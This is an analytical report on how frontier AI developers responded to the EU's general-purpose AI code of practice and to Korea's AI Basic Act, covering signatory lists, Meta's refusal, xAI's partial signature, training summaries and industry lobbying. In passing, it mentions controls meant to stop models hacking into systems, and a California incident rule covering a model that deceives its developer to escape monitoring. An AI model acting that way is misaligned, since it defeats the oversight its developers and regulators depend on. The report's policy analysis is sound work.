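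Microsoft was more restrained. On 18 July, the day Meta announced its refusal, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Reuters that the company would probably sign but still had to read the documents. He welcomed the AI Office's direct engagement (The Star, *Microsoft likely to sign EU AI code of practice, Meta rebuffs guidelines*, 2025). On 31 July, Nanna-Louise Linde, Microsoft's head of European government affairs, confirmed the decision to sign. Her reasons, according to CIO Dive (2025), were building trust in Microsoft's models, supporting the European AI industry and demonstrating the company's "long-standing compliance with EU law". She added that the AI Act was complex and would benefit from simplification.

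Amazon doesn't appear to have published any reasons for signing. On the morning of 31 July, MLex's *Microsoft commits to EU's code of practice for AI models* (2025) named OpenAI, Anthropic, Mistral and Google as the companies that had already confirmed they would sign. Amazon was on the Commission's list the next day.

None of the four companies that explained why they signed announced a change in how it tests or releases its models. This is only weak evidence that the code required nothing new, because a company that has just signed has reason to present itself as already complying. The statements also don't establish whether the companies felt free to refuse. Bertuzzi (2025), in *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released*, reported that the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. Companies that refused did face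 a threat of closer scrutiny, but Meta had refused two weeks before the list of signatories appeared.

### How the list has changed

The first list had 26 full signatories, as Kroet reported that day in *Some 26 tech companies sign up to EU Commission's AI Code*. xAI signed only one chapter, and the Commission has always listed it separately. Stored copies of the page from four dates show the list's later history.

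| Date of copy | Full signatories | Added since previous copy | No longer listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 August 2025 | 26 | – | – |
| 17 April 2026 | 28 | Black Forest Labs, LINAGORA, re-inventa | Re-AuditIA |
| 1 August 2026 | 21 | AI Studio Delta | Accexible, AI Alignment Solutions, Cyber Institute, Euc Inovação Portugal, Humane Technology, Lawise, re-inventa, Virtuo Turing |
| 9 September 2026 | 21 | None | None |

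The latest available copy of the list of signatories, from September, has 18 of the original 26 names, including all six of the large developers, and three new ones. Another signatory, re-inventa, joined after the first list and left before the third.

The European Commission gave no reason for the removals, and no source describes any of them as a withdrawal. Some of these companies may have withdrawn. Others may have asked to come off the list while remaining bound by the code, since the Commission names only signatories that agree to be named. Only providers of general-purpose models, or companies that may become providers, can sign, so the AI Office may have removed firms that turned out to be neither. A company may also have closed or changed its name.

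Eight firms dropped off the list of signatories between mid-April and 1 August 2026, the day before the Commission's enforcement powers began. The timing suggests a review of the list or a reaction to enforcement rather than unrelated decisions, but this is a guess. Either way, the departures are weak evidence about frontier AI, because none of the eight is a well-known model developer.

The list can also leave out companies that have signed. AMD (2025) announced on 20 August 2025 that its laboratory AMD Silo AI had signed the code, and explained that predictable rules would help Europe develop its own AI. None of the three later copies of the list includes the laboratory. This may be because the Commission publishes names only with consent, though AMD had announced the signature publicly.

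### For whom the safety chapter matters

The European Commission says the code's most demanding part, the Safety and Security chapter, concerns only a small number of providers. Most of the 21 signatories probably have no systemic-risk model, so the chapter would not apply to them.

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic clearly have models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, as CSET's 2025 list shows. Mistral, Amazon and Microsoft probably do too, since each trains its own large general-purpose models, but companies rarely publish their training compute, so outsiders cannot be certain. The safety chapter therefore matters now for about six of the 21 full signatories, plus xAI.

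Of the other 15, IBM, ServiceNow, Cohere, WRITER and Aleph Alpha sell AI to businesses, and Black Forest Labs and Bria AI make image models. Almawave, Domyn and the telecoms operator Fastweb are Italian, and Pleias and LINAGORA are French. The rest are Dweve, Open Hippo and AI Studio Delta. For these 15 companies, signing mostly means accepting the transparency and copyright chapters. Some could have more duties later. Cohere, for instance, trains its own large language models, and a bigger one might exceed the threshold.

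The Commission lists Aleph Alpha as a signatory alongside OpenAI and Google, with no note about a missing chapter, but the German company had planned to accept only part of the code. Bertuzzi (2025) reported in *Germany's Aleph Alpha to join EU code of practice for AI models* that, before signing, Aleph Alpha told the AI Office it would endorse the transparency and copyright chapters and leave out the one on systemic risk. The company had stopped trying to build frontier models and moved to AI products for businesses, some of them based on other companies' models.

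The Commission's rules for signing probably account for this. A provider that has no systemic-risk model and plans none may choose to sign the safety chapter, but must then specify which of its models it will apply the chapter to. Such a provider has no duties under Article 55, so it leaves out none of its duties by not signing. xAI, by contrast, left out two chapters that cover duties it does have. Being on the main list therefore seems to mean that a company accepted every chapter relevant to its models. The list does not show which of the smaller signatories also chose to sign the safety chapter.

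The smaller companies' reasons for signing fit this lighter commitment. Aleph Alpha, which had contributed to the code's drafting, praised it in *A Signature and a Stance* for scaling obligations to the size of the provider, for enforcement based on dialogue, and for legal certainty. ServiceNow, an American business software company, wanted to give its customers confidence in its AI products. These are sensible commercial reasons that don't depend on how the code handles catastrophic risk.

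### The Signatory Taskforce

Signing brought a further benefit in early 2026, when the AI Office set up a Signatory Taskforce, which it chairs and any signatory can join. Most have joined, according to *EU AI Office Establishes Signatory Taskforce to Guide Compliance* (Werner, 2026). *AI model developers see EU launch task force* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reports that OpenAI, Google and Microsoft were among the initial members and that the group first met on 30 January. The newsletter *GPAI Signatory Taskforce* (2026) put the number of signatories at 29 that week, which matches the 28 names on the April list plus xAI.

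The Taskforce aims to have companies apply the code consistently. Members discuss with the AI Office what a commitment requires in practice, hear about relevant research and the regulator's expectations, and may comment on guidance documents. The AI Office must call at least one meeting a year, and it held four between January and July 2026.

CADE's *Fourth GPAI Signatory Taskforce meeting discusses AI safety and copyright obligations* gives an example of what members learn. At the meeting on 17 July, two weeks before enforcement began, the AI Office explained how data on the way people use a released model can help a company assess systemic risks. It also discussed "marginal-risk" clauses in companies' safety frameworks, which may let a company proceed with a more capable model because a competitor has released a potentially unsafe one. The AI Office told members to use such clauses only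 in exceptional circumstances and with appropriate safeguards. Members with these clauses therefore heard the regulator's view before it could fine them.

The same meeting covered part of the copyright chapter. Rights holders must be able to find out which crawlers a signatory uses and whether these obey robots.txt, a file that tells crawlers what to leave alone on a website. Signatories must also publish any other methods they use to respect an owner's refusal. Google raised concerns about copyright when it signed, and the Taskforce gives members a regular place to raise such concerns.

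Taskforce members have no vote on enforcement, and the AI Office must still hold public consultations on guidance. But companies that haven't signed have no seat, and neither do rights holders or civil society groups, although the Taskforce may gather their views. This continues the arrangement that members of the European Parliament objected to during the drafting, when developers reportedly saw the final text before legislators did. As a safeguard, the AI Office publishes the rules of procedure, the list of members and a high-level summary of each meeting, subject to commercial confidentiality. CADE's account of the July meeting covers the AI Office's positions but not the companies' replies.

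## Meta's refusal, xAI's single chapter and the developers that stayed silent

Meta and xAI both offer frontier models in Europe. Meta refused to sign the EU code, and xAI signed only one of its three chapters, Safety and Security. The leading Chinese and Korean developers are also missing from the Commission's list of signatories, but none is known to have explained why.

### Meta's two objections

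Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, announced the refusal on LinkedIn on 18 July 2025, eight days after the code came out. "Europe is heading down the wrong path on AI," he wrote, according to Bloomberg Law's *Meta Says It Won't Sign EU's AI Code, Calling It Overreach* (2025). He objected that the code created "legal uncertainties for model developers" and contained measures "which go far beyond the scope of the AI Act", but he didn't specify the uncertainties or the measures. Kroet's *Meta rebuffs EU's AI Code of Practice* reports that he also sided with the European companies that had asked for a pause, and that he warned "over-reach" would slow frontier AI in Europe and hurt firms that build on it.

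The claim that the code exceeds the Act is easier to check, because both texts are public. Article 55 of the Act lists four short duties, none of which concerns how a company organises itself. Under Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter, a signatory must assign responsibility for overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance, according to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026). It must also give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a "healthy risk culture". The chapter requires independent outside evaluators in many cases, whereas Article 55 requires adversarial testing without specifying who should do it. On copyright, the Act requires a policy for complying with EU law, and the code adds steps to prevent infringing output and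 a contact point for complaints.

Kaplan was therefore right that the code contains measures the Act doesn't mention, but it is much less clear that they fall outside the Act's scope. Under Article 56 of the Act, which provides for codes of practice, a code should cover the "measures, procedures and modalities" for assessing and managing systemic risks. Lawmakers left this detail to the code on purpose, and deciding who in a company answers for a risk is an ordinary part of managing it. The copyright additions have weaker support, since Article 56 has no similar passage about copyright. But Meta could have skipped the copyright chapter and signed the safety one, as xAI did 13 days later. It didn't, so its objection either extended to the safety rules or was to the code as a whole.

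The complaint about legal uncertainty is partly right. The code is more definite than the law in places. Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents "without undue delay", and the code sets deadlines of two to fifteen days, depending on the harm. Other parts of the code are vague. A company can't easily prove that it has a healthy risk culture, and 15 months after the code came out the Commission was still publishing research on how to interpret Commitment 8.

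Meta could have made a stronger argument than Kaplan's. The Commission weighs code commitments when it sets a fine, so a signatory can't be sure what it would cost to break a commitment that has no clear basis in the Act. Refusing to sign doesn't remove the uncertainty, though, because Meta must now persuade the AI Office that its own methods are adequate.

The EU's replies dealt more with the consequences of refusing than with Kaplan's reading of the text. Kroet reported that companies that didn't sign would face more inspections. The Commission published its guidelines for model providers the same day. In *Is the AI Act any clearer with respect to GPAI models?* (2025), the law firm Clifford Chance found the guidelines helpful but thought important questions remained.

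The Commission's later opinion that the code is adequate doesn't fully answer Kaplan, because a code can cover everything the Act requires and still require more. The independent experts who led the drafting could offer a different defence, that they had expected the safety duties to apply to only a few companies. Meta must have been one of those they had in mind.

### Where Meta has released its models since

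Meta had already kept models out of Europe before the code existed. In 2024 it withheld a multimodal version of its Llama model, one that handles images as well as text. A spokesperson blamed an "unpredictable" regulatory environment, according to heise online's *Meta*. The licences for later multimodal Llama models gave no rights to companies based in the EU.

Meta did not repeat this after refusing the code. It released Muse Spark, the first of a new family of models, on 8 April 2026, and the model entered the EU market the same day, according to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). The image generator Muse Image also entered the EU market on its release date, 7 July, according to Meta's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026). Meta launched Muse, an AI agent that carries out tasks for its users, in September but did not announce its arrival in the EU until 7 December,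 in *Meet Muse* (2026). GeekRadar's *Meta's Muse arrives in the EU with separate controls* (2026) reports that adults can use it on phones and the web, and that separate settings control what it can read and whether Meta may train on their conversations. The three-month wait could have many causes, including data protection law.

Meta has also changed its approach to open models. Its earlier models had public weights, whereas Fortune (2026) described Muse Spark as mainly an in-house tool at its launch. In October 2026, Meta released a stronger closed model, Muse Wonder, and three days later published the weights of a weaker one, Muse Spark Open. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, said the company would "generally not open-source our most powerful models" because of safety and capabilities. Constantin (2026), in *Meta opens a weaker AI model while keeping the frontier closed*, pointed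 out that the AI Act's open-source exemption rewards this split because it does not cover systemic-risk models.

Meta may gain little from the open-source exemption. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes a licence with "limited commercial terms", and under the Commission's guidelines a licence that restricts commercial use does not count as free and open-source.

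Muse Spark Open may also be a systemic-risk model, in which case no exemption applies. A common estimate of training compute is six times a model's active parameters (the learned numbers it uses at each step) times its training tokens (the small pieces of text, image or sound it learns from). Muse Spark Open has 42 billion active parameters. For Muse Spark, Meta reports more than 10 trillion tokens each of text, images and video, and audio. If both models learned from the same data, the estimate for Muse Spark Open is at least 6 × (42 × 10^9) × (30 × 10^12), or about 7.6 × 10^24 FLOP. That is three quarters of the EU threshold, and the true figure could well exceed the threshold because the token counts are minimums. Muse Wonder, which Wang says has reached the frontier, is even more likely to be a systemic-risk model.

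Meta's training summaries are the clearest public sign of how it complies without the code. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* applies to every provider, including those that have not signed the code. Meta answered "No" to the template's question about whether it had signed the code that includes commitments on copyright opt-outs. Asked how it respects opt-outs, it referred readers to a web page about its crawlers and said the page may change. It gave the same page when asked which websites it had crawled most.

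The AI Accountability Lab, a research group at Trinity College Dublin, grades these summaries. Its *Muse Spark* (2026) gives Meta's summary a C for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, partly because the summary leaves key information to other pages. The lab gave the same grades to most of the summaries from Anthropic, which signed the whole code. By this measure, refusing the code has not made Meta unusually secretive about its training data.

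Much less is public about the safety duties. Meta says it tested Muse Spark Open under its own Superintelligence Scaling Framework and judged that the model met the framework's thresholds for release. Meta is not known to have published a comparison of its framework with the code, and it would owe that explanation to the AI Office, not to the public.

### xAI's single chapter

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, now trades as SpaceXSI and makes the Grok models. It announced its decision on X on 31 July 2025. According to Shah, in *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security*, the company said that it "supports AI safety" and would sign that chapter. It went on to say that other parts of "the AI Act and the Code" were "profoundly detrimental to innovation" and that the copyright provisions were clearly an over-reach. xAI did not respond when Reuters asked whether it would sign the remaining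 chapters, and it never has.

The choice is unusual because a company that only wanted fewer obligations would have left out the demanding safety chapter. xAI's own testing and release policies may have made that chapter easy to accept, or the company may have cared more about its training data than about safety paperwork. xAI's wording doesn't make clear whether it objected to the code or to the law. If it objected to the law, leaving the other chapters unsigned could not help, because Article 53 applies to xAI either way.

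xAI has a stronger case against the copyright chapter than Meta had against the code as a whole, because the chapter's commitments on infringing output and complaints add to a legal duty that Article 53 states in a few lines. But the core of the chapter is harder to call over-reach. The Act itself requires developers to identify and respect opt-outs, and a careful policy would include something close to the commitment not to get around paywalls or crawl known piracy sites. xAI gave no specific objection to the Transparency chapter.

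The European Commission notes beside xAI's name that it must show compliance on transparency and copyright "via alternative adequate means". xAI therefore has to design its own model documentation and copyright policy and be ready to defend both to the AI Office. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests for information to model providers on 24 August 2026. Most of this material goes to the regulator or to customers, so outsiders can't tell how well xAI has complied.

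The public part is the training summary, which xAI first published in July 2026, for Grok 4.5, about a year after the duty began. Maynard, in *What Grok 4.5's New EU Disclosure Adds to the Training-Data Record*, found that xAI reported using every type of source in the template: public, licensed and privately obtained data, its own crawlers, user data and synthetic data. xAI also stated that it has not signed the code and honours opt-out signals directly. This is consistent with its signature on the safety chapter, because the template's question concerns the copyright commitments. The summary does not show how much any source contributed, and its size bands are so wide that Grok 4.5 falls in the same one as an open model with three billion parameters.

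In August, AI Accountability Lab's *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026) criticised the Grok summary for a serious gap, because xAI did not mention child sexual abuse material in the section on removing illegal content. The lab nevertheless gave Grok 4.5 a C for both transparency and usefulness, slightly better than Meta's Muse Spark. xAI is not known to have published a gap analysis for either of the chapters it did not sign.

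### The developers that stayed silent

As far as is known, DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Zhipu have neither signed the EU code nor publicly refused it. The same is true of Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Samsung and Upstage in South Korea. The code, unlike the Hiroshima framework, is open to companies from any country, so the Chinese developers' location doesn't explain why they haven't signed.

The AI Act covers these companies only if they place a model on the EU market. Many of them publish weights that anyone can download, and the Commission's guidelines count uploading a model to a public repository as placing it on the market. A developer can try to avoid this by excluding Europe in its licence. Tencent's December 2024 licence for its video model HunyuanVideo ruled out use in the EU, the UK and South Korea. Arunderan, a European user, quotes the terms in the forum post *Hunyuan License?*.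 If a developer clearly excludes the EU, the provider's duties pass to any company that builds the model into a product and sells it there, even a smaller one.

A company that publishes a training summary is treating the EU rules as applying to it. In early August 2026, the AI Accountability Lab found only one summary from a Chinese developer, MiniMax. By 2 December, the lab's *GPAI Training Transparency* also listed summaries for DeepSeek-V4, four ByteDance models and Tencent's Hy3. The lab may have missed some of these in August, since it complains that summaries are hard to locate. At least four Chinese developers have now published the summary the law requires without signing the voluntary code. DeepSeek-V4 received a D+ on both measures, among the lowest grades, while Hy3's C+ for transparency matched OpenAI's.

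| Developer | EU code | EU training summary found by 2 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Not signed | Yes, for DeepSeek-V4 |
| Alibaba | Not signed | None |
| Moonshot AI | Not signed | None |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | Not signed | None |
| Naver, LG, SK Telecom, Samsung, Upstage | Not signed | None |

The empty entries don't prove a breach. The lab separately lists 46 models that it thinks need a summary but lack one. All of them come from companies that signed the whole code, and none from Alibaba, Moonshot, Zhipu or the Korean companies, which suggests that the lab has looked hardest at signatories. Maynard could not find a summary for Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, but cautioned that the duty depends on whether Moonshot placed the model on the EU market. Models released before August 2025 also have until August 2027 to publish a summary.

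Alibaba and Moonshot are the most important cases. Alibaba's chairman said in Turin in October 2026 that open source was Europe's only route to independence, as Constantin reported, so the company is clearly seeking European users. The AI Accountability Lab drew the AI Office's attention to Moonshot because press reports had compared the company's Kimi K3 with the larger American models. A model that strong probably took more than 10^25 FLOP to train. If Kimi K3 did, and if it is on the EU market, all eight of the Act's duties apply to Moonshot, however open the model's licence is.

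The EU may be a minor market for the Korean developers. Several of them publish weights that Europeans can download, but they sell mainly in Korea, and their models are further from the frontier. Their silence is therefore weaker evidence about the code than Alibaba's.

### What Meta and xAI have signed elsewhere

Meta and xAI were among the first 16 companies to sign the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024. Zhipu, Naver and Samsung, three of the companies that have been silent about the EU code, also signed then, but DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot did not. Signatories promised to set thresholds at which a model's risks would be intolerable, explain how they would stay below them, and not develop or release a model if they couldn't. They also promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025.

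The Seoul commitments are close to the first step of the EU code's safety chapter, so Meta had already accepted the central idea of the rules it later rejected. Meta published a framework just before the Paris summit. xAI published only a draft, which applied to future models. It missed its own May deadline for a final version, which it released in August. Missing the deadline had no consequences for xAI, because the commitments have no regulator and no penalties.

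Publishing a framework also doesn't guarantee that it is good. The Future of Life Institute, which grades companies on safety, gave both Meta and xAI a D+ for their frameworks in its *AI Safety Index* (2025). In its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), Meta rose to a C- and xAI fell to a D. Zhipu received a D- both times.

Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the second pledge, the White House's "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities", on 29 September 2026 after a meeting with President Trump. Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral, which all signed the whole EU code, were not among the six. Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* lists the pledge's main elements: internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend), staff with enough authority to stop models from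 hacking into systems, third-party assessments, and a board-level committee that reviews reports on the controls.

Much of this resembles the parts of the EU code that go beyond the wording of the AI Act. Commitment 8 also covers oversight by senior management, staff with clear responsibilities, and assurance. Meta therefore accepted in Washington several practices that it had declined to commit to in Brussels. This is consistent with Kaplan's complaint, which was that the code went further than the law, not that its measures were unwise. But it makes it hard to believe that Meta found the practices unworkable.

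The difference is that the White House announced no way to enforce the commitment, which Trump called "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as telling the companies to police themselves. Londono (2026), in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, written for the libertarian Cato Institute, welcomed the commitment as a path towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thought it left open other questions about governing frontier AI. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that it was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do.

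The EU's separate code on marking and labelling AI-generated content is, like its code for general-purpose models, a voluntary way to meet a legal duty. Article 50 of the AI Act requires companies that make generative AI to mark its output so that software can detect it, and companies that publish deepfakes to disclose them. These rules began to apply in August 2026.

xAI's response is instructive. It announced that it would add an invisible watermark to text from seven Grok models, in every region, from 7 November, and gave the AI Act as the reason. IT之家's *xAI为Grok生成的文本添加隐形水印，响应欧盟AI法案* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology news site, explains that the watermark lies in the model's choice of words, not in hidden characters. Customers' administrators can switch it off for any model, which weakens it. Even so, a company that calls parts of the EU rules harmful to innovation changed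 its product worldwide because of one of them.

| Pledge | What a company promises | Who checks | If the company breaks it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments (2024) | A published safety framework with risk thresholds, and no release above them | Nobody officially | Criticism |
| White House commitment (2026) | Internal controls, third-party assessments, a board committee | Third parties and the company's own board | Criticism |
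| EU labelling code | Marks that software can detect, and labels on deepfakes | National authorities and the AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if it also breaks Article 50 |
| EU code, safety chapter | A framework, tests and a report to the regulator for each model | AI Office | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, if it also breaks the Act |

Neither company rejects voluntary pledges in general. Enforceability alone doesn't seem to explain which ones they accept, because xAI signed the EU code's safety chapter, which a regulator monitors, and neither company has filed a Hiroshima report, which would have taken a few hours and carried no penalty. Meta's record is consistent with a dislike of detailed rules under a European regulator, but Kaplan's statement is too short to confirm this.

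xAI's objections seem to depend more on a rule's subject than on which regulator imposes it. It has also fought a California law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. On 18 November 2026, xAI asked a federal appeals court to reverse a judge's refusal to block the law temporarily, according to *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (Popular AI, 2026). The court had not published a decision ten days later.

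## How developers have responded to Korea's AI Basic Act since January 2026

Developers cannot sign or refuse Korea's AI Basic Act, so the evidence of their response is in filings, lobbying and public statements. Only Anthropic is known to have finished filing a domestic representative with MSIT. Trade associations have lobbied the ministry to change or delay the rules. Nobody has said publicly that any system meets the three tests in Article 32.

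### Who has filed a representative

The lawyer 이 (2026), in *국내대리인 역할은 무엇?*, lists three tasks for the representative. The representative submits the developer's safety results under Article 32, asks MSIT whether a system counts as "high-impact" (the Act's term for AI in sensitive fields such as lending), and supports the company's safety work on high-impact systems, which includes checking that documents are accurate and current. The representative can be a person or company of any nationality, but must have an address in Korea and be able to deal with users and regulators in Korean. The developer has to report the representative's name and contact details to MSIT and publish them online. If the representative breaks the law while doing these tasks, the Act treats the breach as the developer's own.

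Son, a reporter for the news site DigitalToday, found in spring 2026 that Anthropic was the only foreign AI company to have filed. Anthropic named its subsidiary, Anthropic Korea LLC, with a legal executive at its headquarters as the responsible person. A ministry official told Son that the duty also covered OpenAI, which had not filed. Anthropic formally opened its Seoul office later, on 17 June, and at the opening called Korea one of the world's fastest-growing markets, according to 이 (2026), in *앤트로픽, 한국 법인 본격 가동…"수출통제 곧 해결"*.

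OpenAI had just appointed a representative under a different law, the Personal Information Protection Act, so its position is easy to misread. Since 2 October 2025, that law has required a foreign company with a Korean subsidiary to appoint the subsidiary as its representative. A week before the change, the privacy regulator advised 16 companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Microsoft, to stop using law firms or other outside companies for the role. They had until 2 April 2026, and OpenAI updated its Korean privacy policy on 1 April. The privacy law only requires a company to appoint its representative and name it in the privacy policy, while the AI Basic Act also requires the company to report the appointment to MSIT. OpenAI told Son that it would comply with the AI Basic Act too.

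이 (2026) reported in *국내 대리인 신고 '앤트로픽'뿐…정부, 해외 AI 기업과 연내 회동* that, as of 7 August, Anthropic was still the only company to have completed its filing for a domestic representative. Google had applied and was adding to its application, while OpenAI and others had not completed a filing.

| Developer | AI Basic Act representative, 7 August 2026 | Privacy-law representative |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Filed | Not reported |
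| Google | Applied, not complete | Regulator advised a switch in September 2025 |
| OpenAI | Not filed | Switched by April 2026 |
| Microsoft | Not filed | Regulator advised a switch in September 2025 |
| Meta | Not filed | Regulator advised a switch in September 2025 |
| xAI | Not filed | Not reported |

No report discusses the plans of Microsoft, Meta or xAI, so their entries are inferred from Anthropic being the only company to have finished. Microsoft and Meta far exceed the Act's total revenue threshold, and xAI very probably exceeds the AI revenue threshold. No public report shows that any of the five completed a filing between August and early December 2026.

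There is also a legal question about who must file. Article 36 applies to a foreign business without an address or office in Korea, and several of these companies have Korean subsidiaries. An MSIT official told 이 that the duty depends on which company runs the service, so a developer whose headquarters runs it from abroad may still need a representative. This reading fits the rule's purpose of connecting the ministry with decision-makers, but the wording supports it less clearly, and a company could contest the duty on that ground. None has done so publicly.

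### Why the others held back

The ministry official who spoke to Son said that companies were still settling details such as how much authority a representative should have, and that they worried less about the penalty than about how complying with Korean law might affect their contracts and their position under international law. This is believable, since the company is responsible for the representative's mistakes and the job includes vouching for internal documents. But Anthropic found a workable arrangement in which its subsidiary provides the Korean address and a lawyer at headquarters is the person responsible.

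People in the industry gave two other explanations. They said the large developers had been talking to the ministry since before the Act took effect, so they didn't see a formal filing as urgent. Some may also have been waiting to see whether the rules would change. In May 2026, Democratic Party lawmaker Cho In-chul and colleagues introduced a bill that would make companies report a change of representative, appoint their Korean subsidiary as representative if they have one, and keep a named contact available at all times. The bill is a poor reason to wait, because a company that named its subsidiary now, as Anthropic did, would have little to redo if it passed.

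Waiting also costs developers little. According to the lawyer's column, the fine for not appointing a representative is a flat KRW 20 million, about $13,000, whether it is a company's first violation or its third. MSIT isn't collecting it during the grace period. The official told Son that the ministry had deferred only the punishment, not the duty, but developers have less reason to act on a duty without a set deadline. OpenAI met the privacy law's deadline one day early. If the AI Basic Act's grace period ends on a fixed date, more filings will probably arrive just before then.

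All of these explanations come from officials and unnamed people in the industry. The companies themselves have said almost nothing.

MSIT planned to meet the main foreign developers before the end of 2026 to hear why they were late and press them to file. It argued that a regulator and users needed, at a minimum, a representative to know whom to contact. Meanwhile the National Information Society Agency, a government body, commissioned a study of who should have to appoint a representative, what the representative should do and how the procedure should work. Companies can fairly point out that the government was still working out the details of a duty that had been in force for half a year.

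### The draft notice on Article 32

Article 32 sets out what a frontier developer must do but leaves the method to a ministry notice. By August 2026, MSIT had a draft out for comment. The draft would be binding, unlike the ministry's existing guidelines, and three of its rules matter most to developers:

- The duties fall on the developer of a covered system, and also on any company that turns an uncovered system into a covered one through a "substantial change".
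- All computation related to training counts towards the 10^26 FLOP threshold, including data preparation and fine-tuning (further training that adapts a finished model). A company may leave out computation that did not substantially contribute to performance.
- A company must report a safety incident to MSIT within 24 hours of learning about it. It must report its initial response within seven days of that first report, and the cause, the damage and a plan to prevent a repeat within 15 days of it.

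The longest public response came from BSA (2026), a software trade association whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon Web Services and Cohere. Its member list does not include Anthropic, Google, Meta or xAI. BSA had commented on the Act or its draft rules three times in 2025. On 24 August 2026, it asked MSIT to change the text of the notice and to delay it until a study group had finished reviewing the Act and the government had settled any amendments. It then wanted MSIT to consult again on a new draft.

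### Which of BSA's arguments hold up

BSA's best point concerns companies that adapt someone else's model. Suppose a developer trains a model with 9 × 10^25 FLOP, a little under the Korean threshold, and a customer uses another 1.5 × 10^25 to adapt it, bringing the total to 1.05 × 10^26. If the adapted model also meets the other two tests, the customer must meet every duty in Article 32. These include assessing risks from the original training, which the customer did not run and whose data it cannot see. The original developer knows the most about the model but has none of these duties. BSA proposed that a company which modifies a model should answer only for the risks its changes create. The case would be rare because few companies adapt models on this scale, but the draft does put the burden on the wrong party.

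BSA is also right that the draft leaves key terms open, with no definition of a "substantial change" or of when computation has contributed substantially to performance. Companies fine-tune models routinely, and one near the threshold needs to know which projects would put it over. MSIT could fix this by adding a few definitions, without postponing anything.

BSA wants Article 32 to apply to models rather than systems because the threshold measures training, but this argument is only partly convincing. A system combines one or more models with other parts for a particular use, so hundreds of systems can share one model. Another of the tests concerns the effect on people's lives, safety and rights, which depends heavily on what a system can do and where a company uses it. An AI agent with access to bank accounts, for example, poses risks that its model alone does not. If the duty covered only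 models, nobody would have to assess those risks under Article 32.

BSA objected to the draft's definitions and deadlines for incidents. The draft defines a risk partly by reference to fundamental rights, and Korea's constitution protects many of them, including equality, choice of occupation, privacy, free expression and property. A company could therefore struggle to tell a reportable violation from an ordinary wrong answer. BSA warned that companies would report too much, or look for fewer risks so that they have fewer incidents to report. The second effect would be perverse, and MSIT should take it seriously. But BSA's position is not quite consistent, because it also accepted that the draft clearly reserves reporting for severe cases.

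BSA's proposed replacement would go too far the other way, limiting reporting to concrete harm such as death, serious injury or major property damage. The European Commission counts the theft of a model's weights as a serious incident. California's law, which BSA cited as an example to follow, covers some cases in which a model deceives its developer to escape monitoring, even if nobody has been hurt. Under BSA's wording, a developer could lose control of a model and have nothing to report until serious harm occurred. BSA also wanted the deadline to start only when a company has confirmed an incident, which would give companies a reason to investigate slowly.

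BSA's complaint about the 24-hour deadline is fair, though the gap is smaller than it looks at first.

| Rules | Time allowed for the first report |
|---|---|
| Korea, draft notice | 24 hours |
| EU code, safety chapter | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
| New York, from 2027 | 72 hours |

BSA based its European comparison on the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems rather than frontier models, but the EU code's deadlines also show that Korea would have the shortest deadline for most incidents. In the first report, however, a company only has to say that an incident has happened, which takes much less work than explaining it. The 15-day deadline for the final report is harder to defend, because a company may not yet know the cause of a complicated failure. BSA's alternative, a report as soon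 as practicable, has no end date. A fixed date with an option to extend it would deal with both problems.

BSA's request to postpone the whole notice would prolong the uncertainty it complained about. Article 32 has been in force since January, so without the notice developers still owe the duties but know less about how to meet them. BSA did have a strong reason to ask for a delay, because the law was likely to change. The study group, which MSIT set up in March 2026 with academics, industry associations and civil society groups, was expected to consider whether training compute is still the right test, whether the duties should apply to models or systems, and who should bear them. A company that built its procedures around the draft could have had to rebuild them within a year. BSA was also asking MSIT to wait for a process in which BSA itself takes part.

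On 12 September, less than three weeks after BSA's filing, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed pacing frontier development so that safety measures could catch up. *배경훈 부총리 "AI에 필요한 건 '속도조절'이 아니라 '속도책임'"* (안, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis agreed. Altman was therefore calling for safety to keep up while BSA, which includes OpenAI, was asking Korea to hold back its detailed safety rules. A trade association doesn't speak for each member on every point, and OpenAI has not commented publicly on the notice.

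### Pressure from Korean business and from parliament

In October, the Federation of Korean Industries, which represents large Korean companies, asked for 19 changes to the Act. According to 박 (2026), in *사내용 AI까지 규제?*, one of its complaints was that AI used only inside a company faces the same rules as a service for customers. That argument makes sense for a tool that summarises meetings, but much less for a bank that uses its own AI to screen loan applicants. At a seminar in November, Kang Ji-won, a lawyer at Bae, Kim & Lee, warned that a lender that does this could already read the Act as not covering it, because it provides loans and not AI, as 김 (2026) reported in *어디까지 고영향 AI인가…AI기본법 적용 현장서 혼선*. Applicants might then never learn that AI had assessed them.

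A broad exemption for internal use would also be risky for frontier models. If lawmakers extended it to Article 32, a developer could use a highly capable model internally for research or security work without having to report the risks to the ministry until it offered the model to customers.

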